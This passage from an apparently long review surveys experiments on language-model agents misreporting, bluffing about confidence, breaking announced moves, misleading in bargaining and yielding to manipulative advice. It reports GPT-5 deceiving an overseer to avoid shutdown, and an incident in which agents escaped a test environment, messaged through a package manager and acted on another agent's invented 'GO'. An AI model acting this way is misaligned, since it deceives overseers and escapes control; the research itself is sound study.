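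A level-1 sender, which expects the receiver to believe it, does the same thing. Hsieh and Wang put most of their students at level 1 or level 2, so the models varied less than people and reasoned slightly less far ahead. But the models may not have reasoned about the receiver at all. The payoff-maximizing prompt gave the model the true value and the bias, and set its goal as an action close to their sum. A model that just added the two numbers and reported the result would look like a level-1 sender.

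Stressing honesty instead of payoffs made a negligible difference to how much the messages revealed. But how much a message reveals is a poor measure of honesty, because a true report and a report with a constant added reveal the value equally well. At a bias of 0.01, nearly all the reports included the added constant with either prompt, so the appeal to honesty didn't prevent misreporting there.

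### Able to be vague but not inclined to

The models might reveal so much because they can't work out the equilibrium. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told each model how many cells the most informative equilibrium has. That number and the bias are enough to calculate where each cell begins and ends. They then counted how often a message named a correct cell.

With the hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash used the equilibrium cells in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%, and the four models without extended reasoning almost never did. No model used the equilibrium cells without the hint, so the reasoning models had the ability but used it only when the prompt pointed them to it.

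That ability may come partly from memory, since the formula for the cells is standard and probably appears in the models' training data. To check, the researchers gave the models a false hint with two more cells than the true number. No equilibrium has that many cells. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and named a true equilibrium cell in 9% to 35% of its messages. The other models did so in 2% at most. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the false hint and sent labels such as "Interval 9", so its correct answers to the true hint may have come from either calculation or memory.

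Using the cells would also have been a mistake in this experiment. The hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The receiver program learned its discount from the finished set of messages, so a model that consistently revealed everything got the small loss that, in theory, only senders who can commit to full disclosure get. The experiment therefore doesn't show what these models would do if being vague reduced their loss.

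An error in the receiver program almost hid the effect of the hint. The program originally took the first number in every message and fitted one straight line between those numbers and the true values. That worked for messages such as "0.52". But after the hint, a model might write "Interval 7" or say that the value lay between 0.51 and 0.74, and the program treated 7 and 0.51 as points on the same scale. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct seven-cell division in 80% of its messages, yet the program measured only two cells and an information score of 0.17.

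The researchers found the error by checking the text of the messages without any fitted model. When they made the program read each format separately, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. They also corrected a penalty for extra cells that was so large the program could never count more than two. An alternative program based on sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) couldn't recover the numbers' values and made nearly full revelation look like babbling. A receiver that misunderstands the format can therefore mistake an informative sender for one that conveys nothing.

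### Confidence reports that win work

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that reports how likely it is to succeed at a task. A user can do the task themselves, with effort valued at 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 to attempt it. Success is worth 1 to the user. The agent succeeds at easy tasks 85% of the time and at hard tasks 15% of the time, and only the agent knows which kind it faces. It reports either high or low confidence, and it collects the fee even if it fails.

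A user who does the task themselves is left with 0.50, so delegating is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. A user who knew which tasks were easy would delegate those and keep the hard ones. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able enough to find most tasks easy. The user and the agent interact twice, and the user sees how the agent performs only after delegating.

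Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium if the reports affect the agent's pay. Suppose the user believes every agent is truthful. The user then takes high confidence to mean that the task is easy, and assumes any failure is one of the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence and collect the fee without risking the loss of trust that would have kept it honest.

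If the user suspects that some agents bluff, failure can be costly. Suppose that one failure would lose the agent the next job, while a success or an honest low report would keep it. Let $\delta$ be the weight the agent puts on the current fee and $1-\delta$ the weight it puts on the next one. A bluff on a hard task gains the current fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next. The agent therefore bluffs every time if

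$$\delta > 0.85(1-\delta),$$

which holds when $\delta$ is above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then go back to blaming failures on bad luck. If the user trusts the agent so much that a failure wouldn't cost it the next job, it always bluffs.

An agent can also benefit from understating its confidence, but only if the user takes low confidence to be at least as good a sign of an easy task as high confidence. In equilibria where this happens, strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones. An agent with a hard task may claim high confidence so that the user turns it down and never sees it fail. Honest agents report high confidence on easy tasks, which weakens this reversal, so it can occur only if the user thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest.

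Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent. They told the model its exact chance of success in the prompt, so a false report couldn't come from a misjudgment. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of hard tasks. It claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks, so it almost never understated its confidence.

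The model bluffed less often than it would in equilibrium. In trusted states with the greatest weight on the current fee, the equilibrium is to bluff every time, but the model bluffed 72% of the time. Before each choice, it had to write down the payoff it expected from each report. These payoffs implied that a high report would win the job about 68% of the time in cases where the user would certainly have delegated. When the model's own figures favored one report, it chose that report 95% of the time.

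The model's reports thus followed its own estimates of its payoff, but the prompt had instructed it to do this. The prompt told the model to maximize its payoff, described it as "STRATEGIC" and said that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points to good evidence that models deceive when instructed to, and treats the evidence for spontaneous deception separately. The 56% is closer to evidence of instructed deception, even though the prompt never ordered the model to lie.

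The model may also have been acting out a role. When an early version of the prompt gave the payoffs without explaining what the user wanted, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent says the opposite of the truth, and it understated its confidence on easy tasks. The researchers discarded that version. Among the others, the rate of bluffing on hard tasks ranged from 56% to 86%, depending on how they phrased the question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses whether this kind of role-play counts as strategic deception. In that study, larger and newer models that were shown the prompts from an existing honesty test generally found most of the settings unconvincing.

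In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chance of success. Arghal and colleagues asked it multiple-choice mathematics questions, once outside the game and once as part of it, and let it report any confidence from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Excess of confidence over accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
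| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when stated confidence is at least 0.9 | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The model's overconfidence doubled, but about two thirds of the increase came from worse answers and only a third from higher stated confidence. The researchers couldn't establish why the answers got worse. A longer prompt or the extra work of planning a report might have made them worse without any intent to mislead. The drop in the fourth row is better evidence of a change in reporting. It means that in the game, a user could infer much less from the model's confidence about which answers were right.

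*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that agents systematically inflate their stated confidence when it decides how a system allocates work. Helping the agents calculate their payoffs substantially reduced the inflation, so some of it probably came from agents wrongly expecting to gain by overstating their confidence. An inflated report therefore isn't always a sign of skillful strategy.

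### Losses that a discount can't recover

A user who knows exactly how often an agent bluffs may still not be able to tell which reports are bluffs. Suppose half of 100 tasks are easy and every agent reports as gpt-oss-120b did. The agents report high confidence on about 49 easy tasks and 28 hard ones. Compared with doing the task themselves, the user gains 0.25 on average by delegating an easy task and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one.

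With honest agents, the user would delegate the 50 easy tasks and gain 12.5. A naive user, who takes reports at face value, delegates all 77 tasks with high reports and loses 0.35. A user who knows the bluffing rate works out that high reports succeed just under 60% of the time, and stops delegating. This user avoids the loss but still forgoes the gain of 12.5, because they can't tell from a high report whether the task is easy.

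Arghal and colleagues did a fuller calculation over both rounds, with honest and strategic agents mixed in proportion to the user's beliefs. Bluffing lost a naive user 68% of the gains that honest agents would have produced. Even a user who knew the reporting rule and responded optimally suffered 71% of that loss, or about 48% of the potential gains. Knowing the rule could therefore recover only about 20% of the potential gains.

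The unrecoverable share of the loss rose from 59% when the user thought honesty unlikely to 95% when they thought it very likely. A trusting user still has good reason to delegate on a high report after allowing for some bluffs, so knowing the bluffing rate changes few decisions. The calculation rests partly on theory, because the researchers measured the model's reports only in the first round and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second, which accounts for about two thirds of the naive user's loss.

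The senders in the Crawford–Sobel experiment also exaggerated, but they sent a different message for each true value, so the receiver could correct for the exaggeration. The agent in the confidence game has only two messages. When it reports high confidence on a hard task, it sends the same message as an agent with an easy task, so correcting for exaggeration can't reveal which task the agent had.

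The payoffs differ as well. A sender at 0.40 with a bias of 0.12 wants an action of 0.52 and would be worse off with an action of 1, whereas the confidence agent wants the job whether the task is easy or hard. If every agent were like this, a single round of cheap talk would convey nothing. A high report stays informative only because some agents are honest and others fear for their reputation.

The results on the mathematics questions suggest that a richer set of messages isn't enough to prevent distortion. The model could have reported its confidence to three decimal places, but in the game it reported exactly 1 in 56% of cases. An agent that wants to be hired whatever the task has a reason to use the top of any scale. However, the comparison isn't controlled, because the two experiments used different models and prompts.

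### Announced moves and reports of fact

A broken promise is not by itself evidence of misreporting, because the speaker may have meant it at the time. An agent that says "I will contribute three tokens" may intend to do so and then not follow through. By contrast, a sender that believes a job needs 10 hours but reports 12 is already contradicting its own belief when it makes the report.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. Each model read in its prompt which move it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, and then chose its actual move. The models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of cases, with model averages ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

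The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same choices. The models therefore hadn't chosen to promise anything, and the prompt told them to maximize their payout. In the public-goods game, each player starts with five tokens and can put any number into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. With three players, a contributed token returns only half a token to its owner, so a player always earns the most by contributing nothing. The assigned announcements were spread evenly from 0 to 5, so a model that ignored its announcement and always contributed nothing would break it five times in six, or 83% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke theirs at that rate.

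Some of the broken announcements also harmed nobody. In the weakest-link game, a player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. If a model has announced an effort of 5 and the others have announced 2, keeping to 5 earns it −4. Dropping to 2 earns it 2 without lowering the others' payoffs. When models could profit from a change that harmed nobody, they made one in 73% of cases, compared with 38% when the profitable change would harm the group.

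Another model, GPT-5.1, judged the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and found that most of it showed little or no awareness that the move contradicted an announcement. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly maximizing payoffs without reflection, though written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a choice. This is a reason to distrust an agent's announced plans, but it doesn't show that the agent would have made a false announcement.

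Letting the model write its own message gives a better test. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models choose a move and then write to another player who hadn't yet moved. In the main game, one player won if the two moves matched and the other won if they differed. If a model named a move other than the one it had chosen, it was misreporting a choice it had already made. Nothing in the prompt suggested lying.

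Models sometimes make careless mistakes, so the researchers also ran versions of the game in which a false message couldn't help. In one, every outcome paid zero. In another, the other player had moved before the message arrived. Eleven of the 18 models misstated their move significantly more often in the main game than in the zero-payoff version, and eleven did so more often than when the message came too late. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the effect of changing the payoffs remained significant in four models. Careless mistakes can't easily explain these differences, because they should be about as common when a false message is useless.

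A reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced false messages in eight models. Taylor and Bergen define deception by its function, as biologists do when they call a bird deceptive for feigning an injury, and they don't claim that any model intended to deceive. Training could have produced a habit of sending misleading messages in competitive situations without teaching the model to represent what the other player believes. Such a habit is still a problem for a receiver, because the messages are least reliable when the sender has something to gain.

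### AI and human recipients

Honesty towards people may not carry over to other AI agents. In a small 2026 test, GPT-5 played the leader of a team of AI agents at a fictional company. It had wrongly cleared a warning, which led to a failure, and had to explain this to an overseer. If it admitted the mistake, the company might shut it down or narrow its role. GPT-5 deceived the overseer in 56% of runs when the overseer was human and in 94% when it was another AI.

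In one variation, the overseer was still an AI, but a separate director told GPT-5 about the review and took no part in it. GPT-5 deceived the overseer in 45 of 50 runs when the director was an AI and in 29 of 50 when the director was human. Having a person involved in the process seems to have mattered more than who read the report. There was a similar gap between human and AI evaluators in a second scenario, where the agent could inflate its team's performance figures.

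The prompt said the overseer would accept the report without checking it, so a lower risk of getting caught shouldn't explain the difference if GPT-5 treated that as true. Other possible explanations don't involve strategy. Safety training mostly concerns conversations with people, so its effects may be weaker when no person is present. A story with only AI agents may also seem more obviously fictional, which could make the model more likely to play a dishonest character.

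The test covered one model and two scenarios, and in both the agent was protecting itself. Attempts to repeat it with newer models gave no clear result because those models too often suspected they were being tested. An older Claude model lied in nearly every run, so the test could not show whether it lied more to some recipients than to others. The finding is a reason to test honesty between agents separately, but it is too narrow to determine how much a scheduler should discount an agent's request.

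Models also differ so much that results from one may be a poor guide to another. In the game in *Four Bridges* (2026), one AI agent knew which room was deadly and the others didn't. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 6% of runs when it was GPT-5.6 Terra and in every run when it was Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.6. Rates ranged from 6% to 90% among GPT models and from 59% to 100% among Claude models. A scheduler that receives reports from several models would therefore need to measure each model's reports separately, even for models from the same company.

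## Do language models correct for distortion in what they are told?

A good receiver reduces a reported figure by the amount the sender probably added, given the sender's motive. If agents on the cluster pad their requests by 2 hours, a scheduler should read a request for 12 hours as 10. It corrects too little if it reads the request as 12, and too much if it reads it as 8. A scheduler can also base its correction on the wrong cue. If it trusts every request that comes with a technical explanation and cuts the others, padders will attach explanations, and honest agents that don't will lose 2 hours they need.

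Language models have made all three mistakes in experiments. But few experiments measure how much models discount a report, because that requires telling the model what the sender stands to gain and checking whether the discount changes to match. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and others of models' sensitivity to speakers' incentives. Models sometimes weighed incentives as well as they should in controlled settings, but did worse with realistic material such as online advertising.

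### Bargaining with someone who knows more

Motives are obvious in bargaining, since a seller gains if the buyer thinks its costs are high. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models bargain over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. The seller's lowest acceptable price was always below the buyer's highest, so some price would benefit both. In each of up to six rounds, the two sides simultaneously sent a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they never agreed, both earned nothing.

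In some trials both sides knew both limits. In others, only the seller or only the buyer knew both, or each side knew only its own. A side that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from. For rice, the seller's limit was between \$1.20 and \$2.10 and the buyer's between \$2.10 and \$3.00. The researchers varied what each side knew about the limits, but not what it knew about the other's knowledge, so the experiment can't show whether a buyer becomes warier on learning that the seller is better informed.

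GPT-5.2, given both limits, scored the transcripts on two scales from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 0 means the agent lied outright about its own limit, and 4 means it was fully open even against its own interest. On the credulity scale, 0 means the agent completely distrusted claims it couldn't check, 2 means it evaluated claims critically, and 4 means it trusted them completely. The table covers the trials in which only one side knew both limits. The gains are the difference between the two limits.

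| Model | Informed seller's honesty | Uninformed buyer's credulity | Uninformed buyer's share of gains | Informed buyer's honesty | Uninformed seller's credulity | Uninformed seller's share of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 70% | 1.02 | 2.59 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 69% | 1.01 | 2.61 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 66% | 1.16 | 2.35 | 62% |
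| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 59% | 1.26 | 2.51 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 58% | 1.23 | 2.69 | 64% |

Informed agents mostly misled the other side without telling outright lies, and uninformed agents were somewhat too trusting by the judge's standard. The uninformed side still got the better deal with every model, although a buyer who takes reports closer to face value than the seller's motives justify should overpay. Standard bargaining theory also predicts the opposite result. For example, if the seller's limit is \$1.80 and the buyer's is \$2.60, an even split gives a price of \$2.20, but a buyer that gets 70% of the gains pays \$2.04. The models reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials, so uninformed agents rarely lost a deal by bargaining hard.

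Uninformed agents did well because they started from the favorable end of the range they had been given. In about two thirds of trials, the other side couldn't profitably accept their first offer. Informed agents made softer first offers and conceded more than they did when both sides were informed, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's games, the uninformed buyer lost about half of its advantage and the uninformed seller kept nearly all of it. The informed side's misleading messages therefore didn't win it a better price, which means an agent's trusting replies can be a poor guide to how much a false claim costs it.

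The credulity scores also depend on which model judges. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a second model, GLM 5.2, score the trials again. The two judges ranked the experiments almost identically for honesty, but their absolute scores differed. GPT-5.2's scores showed agents being less trusting when neither side knew the other's limit, while GLM 5.2's scores showed no such skepticism among sellers. Each trial in the table also had the same model on both sides, which may have produced patterns that wouldn't appear between different models.

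The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit. Training the buyer moved the price in the buyer's favor by 45% of the available gains, and training the seller moved it in the seller's favor by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. Trained buyers and sellers both became less honest, although nothing in the training rewarded deception. The training didn't make them generally more suspicious, and trained buyers became slightly more trusting when neither side knew the other's limit.

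The trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared when the researchers removed the messages, so the untrained seller had probably accepted lower prices because of what the buyer wrote. With one training method, the seller obtained an average price above the buyer's limit. A trade requires the buyer to offer at least the final price, so these buyers were offering more than they knew the goods were worth to them, which even a true claim about the seller's costs would not justify.

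### Forecasts that a customer gains by inflating

Companies face the scheduler's problem when they plan production. In a 2011 experiment by Özer, Zheng and Chen, a manufacturer privately saw a demand forecast and reported it to a supplier, which then chose how much capacity to build. The manufacturer wanted plenty of capacity to meet demand, but the supplier bore the cost of building too much. The report was not binding and the manufacturer faced no penalty for inflating it, so standard theory predicts that it conveys nothing and the supplier ignores it. However, people playing the manufacturer gave higher reports when their forecasts were higher, and those playing the supplier built more after higher reports. Several research groups later repeated the experiment and found the same.

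In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) had language models play both manufacturer and supplier and told them to maximize profit. They tested 11 models, now old, ranging from GPT-3.5 and small Llama models to DeepSeek-V3, none of them a dedicated reasoning model. All 11 sent informative forecasts as manufacturers, and ten of them built more as suppliers when they received higher forecasts. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, didn't use the forecasts it received, which could reflect extreme distrust, but a model that small may also have failed to follow the task.

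These results show that the other ten models didn't ignore the reports, but they don't show whether the models discounted them by the right amount. Suppose the true forecasts are 80, 100 and 120, and the manufacturer adds 20 to each. A supplier that subtracts nothing builds 100, 120 and 140. One that subtracts 20 builds the right amounts, and one that subtracts 40 builds 60, 80 and 100. Capacity is perfectly correlated with the reports in all three cases, so a test for positive correlation can't distinguish them.

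A supplier can also pass the test while making little use of the reports. Zhang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of Llama 3.3 70B and found that it often responded to uncertainty by settling on one quantity and repeating it. People changed their decisions more from round to round. Even the strongest models differed noticeably from people in how widely their choices varied, so the human results are a poor guide to how much a model will discount a report.

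### Following advice they would rate as harmful

Robinson and colleagues tested six models as agents on 24 tasks in which bad advice could do real damage. The agent had to find a safe download among copies of real malware sites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. A separate model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent the agent a suggestion at each step. In some runs GPT-5 was told to help, and in others it was told to steer the agent away from the best choice or towards the worst. The agent was told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

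On average, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks on their own, 91% with good advice, and only 31% with harmful advice. Across models and tasks, doing well alone didn't reliably predict doing well under harmful advice. Harmful advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 75 percentage points in the web task but by only 10 in the coding task.

The agents could have used their own judgment to resist harmful suggestions, but they failed to. In another version of the experiment, they had to rate each suggested action from −1 to 1 before seeing where it led. They gave harmful suggestions an average rating of −0.47 and good ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents trusted the adviser naively, and suggest that training models to satisfy users may have taught them to. Alternatively, being asked for a rating may have led the agents to make an evaluation they otherwise wouldn't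 have made.

A similar failure occurred outside a designed test, in a July 2026 security incident. According to Robinson and colleagues, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and used a package manager as a shared message board. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack the external company Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with an invented six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the post as authorization and ran the code, although nothing suggested that the other agent had any authority.

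### Warnings that reduce trust in good advice too

Robinson and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, warning the agent that its adviser's recommendation could be helpful or manipulative and that it should follow the recommendation only if it believed it was correct. They also built a "vigilance harness", a program that prompts the model in separate conversations to say what it would do without advice and how good the suggested action looks. The program then chooses between the two actions. The table shows average success rates.

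| Adviser | No protection | Warning | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 31% | 49% | 67% |
| Helpful | 91% | 76% | 74% |

The harness brings agents back close to the 71% of tasks they solved alone, whether the advice is good or bad. If half of all advisers were harmful, agents would solve about 70% of the tasks with the harness, no more than they would without an adviser. If nine in ten advisers were helpful, agents would solve about 85% without the harness and only 73% with it. Whether the harness is worth using therefore depends on how common harmful advisers are, which the agent has to know or estimate.

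The formula inside the harness explains why it rejects so much good advice. It keeps a trust score $\lambda$ for the adviser. If that score starts at 0.5 and the model rates the suggested action $v$, the score after one suggestion is

$$\lambda=0.5+\frac{v|v|}{4}.$$

When the adviser and the model favor different actions, the harness follows the adviser only if $\lambda$ exceeds the model's estimated success rate without advice. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, $v$ must be above about 0.89. For good suggestions, $v$ averaged 0.54, which raises the score only to 0.57. In the shopping and coding tasks, the agent makes just one decision, so a helpful adviser cannot build trust. The harness could use good advice better if it began with a well-founded estimate of how reliable advisers are.

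A separate experiment distinguishes a readiness to give in from an ability to tell who is right. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, asked seven models questions and then had a simulated user insist on a different answer. The user was wrong when the model had been right, and right when the model had been wrong. The researchers measured discrimination with a statistic from signal detection theory:

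$$d'=z(H)-z(F).$$

Here $H$ is how often the model gives in to a user who is right, $F$ is how often it gives in to one who is wrong, and $z$ converts each rate to a position on a bell curve. A model that gives in to 80% of users who are right and 20% of those who are wrong scores about 1.7, and one that gives in to 50% and 5% scores about the same. The second model gives in less often but is no better at distinguishing users who are right from users who are wrong.

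The two GPT-6 models in the study scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave in to wrong users at most 25% of the time. The three Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below 0.9 and gave in to wrong users in 53% to 97% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. Llama 3.3 70B gave in almost every time, whether the user was right or wrong.

Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to treat a user's unsupported claim as a reason to recheck their answer, not to change it. When users claimed authority, Llama gave in to wrong users 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections, down from 99%. Under some kinds of pressure, Llama did get better at distinguishing valid corrections from wrong ones, partly because it had started out agreeing with almost everyone. GPT-6 Luna changed its answers less often but got no better at making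 this distinction, and Ministral 3B's behavior hardly changed.

Telling a scheduler to be generally suspicious is like telling it to discount every request more, including the honest ones. To discount more accurately, it needs information that distinguishes padded requests from honest ones.

### Signs of expertise that anyone can add

Models often look in the wrong place for signs of whether a report is reliable. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company retains. In one version, one of the sources, an analyst, gave only an estimate. In a second, the analyst also described a sensible method with supporting statistics. In a third, the method was the same but the statistics were impossible. The analyst claimed to know the retention rate to within 0.03 percentage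 points from 2,400 accounts, which would take a sample of roughly eight million.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, the analyst's description of a method moved the models' estimates strongly towards the analyst's. Adding valid statistics moved them further, and impossible statistics had about 74% of that additional effect. When the same models reviewed the retention claim on its own, they identified the impossible precision at least 95% of the time. But in the chat, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the precision in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often relied on the analyst even when they did question it.

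Citing a technical-sounding method that didn't suit the question barely increased the models' trust in a claim. Some of the impossible statistics were hard to spot. In a marketing example, the models rarely found the flaw even when they reviewed the claim on its own, so their trust in it shows a gap in knowledge. The retention example is better evidence that models fail to use what they know.

When prompted to check the statistics, models that relied less on impossible ones usually relied less on valid ones too, which Pradhan and Goley describe as blanket skepticism. But the drops weren't always equal. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the analyst, a prompt to verify consistency lowered Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.24 and on valid ones by 0.05. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the drops were 0.15 and 0.17. So prompting helped some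 models partly separate good evidence from bad, but the same prompt didn't necessarily help others.

Basta and colleagues found a similar problem with citations. Their simulated users sometimes named a textbook without reporting what it said, and the agent had no way to look it up. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. Compared with plain disagreement, a citation made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling whether the user was right. Stronger wording generally had little effect, though it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in.

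A method section or a textbook title takes little effort to write, so a strategic sender that knows readers respond to them will include them. Once senders who pad their reports and honest senders both include them, readers can't use them to tell the two apart. A check that the sender can't fake works better. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had the models act as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never made the change without confirmation, whatever the user said, and they carried out at least 98% of the confirmed requests. Llama was among the five, although it had abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure.

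### How many steps ahead models reason

A receiver that knows a sender's motive still has to predict how the sender will act on it. In level-k terms, the scheduler gets the right answer when it reasons at the same level as the sender. Researchers have measured models' level of reasoning, mostly with guessing games in which nobody sends a message.

In many such games, two different levels lead to the same move, so the move can't reveal a player's level. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed four games that avoid this. In one, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and earn that amount, plus a bonus of 24 for naming exactly 2 less than the other player. A player that ignores its opponent names 70, a level-1 player names 68, a level-2 player names 66, and so on down to 50. The other games were an auction in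 which losers also pay their bids, a game of dividing a fixed sum, and a five-player version of the number game.

Four models played against opponents at ten levels of reasoning. Either the prompt described the opponent's level, or the model had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the models chose exactly the right response. For the inferred levels, it uses only the move histories with the least randomness.

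| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a number | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Five-player number game | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game when told the opponent's level, usually because it reasoned correctly but stopped one step short. The shortfall began beyond level 4, around where the prompts switched from describing the opponent's thinking to giving a level number. Sonnet may therefore have counted the levels differently, as researchers also do, rather than reached a limit on its reasoning.

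In this condition, models that wrote that they expected a certain move from their opponent nearly always chose the best response to it. They did so less consistently when they worked from past moves. When an opponent didn't reason about them at all, they identified its behavior correctly but responded as if it were several levels more sophisticated. A scheduler that made this mistake would recognize that a request was honest and still cut it.

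Models were more accurate in trials where they wrote about what the opponent expected of them. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, chose correctly in 21% of these trials and in 10% of the others. The extra reasoning may not have caused the difference, since the models may have written more about the opponent in easier trials.

### Adapting to the other player

A scheduler also has to notice when senders change their behavior. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested whether models adjust to others during a repeated game in which groups of four agents decided over ten rounds how much to contribute to a shared pot. People typically contribute less as they see others contribute less, and their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round in the human data that Teo used. The models' contributions rose slightly on average, regardless of model size. When told in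 advance what others would contribute, the largest model adjusted its own contribution about as much as people do. It could therefore respond to others, but apparently didn't revise its expectations during play.

Teo also found that larger models tended to reason more deeply in a game where players guess a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. The pattern had exceptions. The largest model always guessed about 44.4, which is two thirds of two thirds of 100. That is two steps of reasoning if the model started from 100, but less than one if it started from 50, as researchers usually assume. Researchers therefore can't infer a player's depth of reasoning from its guess unless they know where it started. All of Teo's models were from the old Qwen 2.5 family and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the lack of adaptation may not carry over to current models.

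A model whose choices improve with experience may be continuing a trend rather than reasoning about other agents. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tested this with groups of 50 agents that chose whether to join a shared project at a changing price. Each agent's benefit grew with the number of others who joined. Liu and colleagues compared prices that rose or fell steadily with prices that jumped up and down. In equilibrium, the number of agents who join depends only on the current price, so the order of past prices shouldn't matter.

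When the benefit from others joining was large, seeing past rounds helped GPT-5 more if prices followed a steady trend. Its average distance from equilibrium attendance fell from 11.1 agents to 5.2 when prices rose, but only from 18.7 to 13.9 in one of the sequences where prices jumped. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model was mainly extrapolating, but their results for a small benefit support this less well. In that case, seeing past rounds cut the error from 6.2 to 2.2 with rising prices and from 17.2 to 4.3 in another jumping sequence, a larger proportional improvement even though there was no steady trend to follow.

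The first figure in each pair, the error without access to past rounds, shouldn't depend on the order of the prices, because the model can't know that order. Yet it ranged from 6.2 to 17.2 across different orders of the same prices. Something else must have varied between runs, and its effect may have been as large as the one under study. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from extrapolation.

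### From guessing games to reading reports

The guessing games leave out much of what a reader of reports has to do. Their prompts state the payoffs, whereas a scheduler may have to guess how badly an agent wants extra hours and what it would lose by making a false request. Unlike a bare number, a report also has a literal meaning, which could lead a model to start by trusting it. Good scores in these games show that a model can work through a chain of best responses when it knows how far to go, but the advice experiments suggest that it often won't start one when a colleague's message arrives in the middle of a task.

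Deeper reasoning also wouldn't help a scheduler whose senders add their bias only once, as most models did in the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues. A scheduler with good records may not need to reason about senders, because it can subtract the average gap between past reports and the actual values. It would still have to notice if agents started asking for more to offset the subtraction, and Teo's small models showed no sign of such updating in a repeated game.

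## Does distortion spread through groups of language-model agents?

If distortion spreads among language models as the theory describes, it should do so in four steps: some agents misreport, others come to expect it, those others act differently, and agents that had been honest then change their own reports. Experiments with groups of language models show parts of the first three steps, and cheating clearly spreads from agent to agent. None shows an honest agent changing its reports because it expects a reader to discount them.

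### Telling the process from its rivals

Reports could become more distorted across a group for other reasons. Agents may imitate what they see others do, or they may make mistakes. Agents that run on the same model may also share a habit of padding their requests, without influencing one another.

Suppose an agent on the cluster has a 10-hour job and wants the scheduler to reach the right figure. An experimenter could independently vary whether the agent sees others pad their requests by 2 hours and whether the scheduler subtracts anything. The table shows what the agent would report under each explanation if it knew the scheduler's rule.

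| Explanation | No padding in view, no discount | Padding in view, no discount | Padding in view, discount of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the discount | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Imitation | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Shared habit of adding 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
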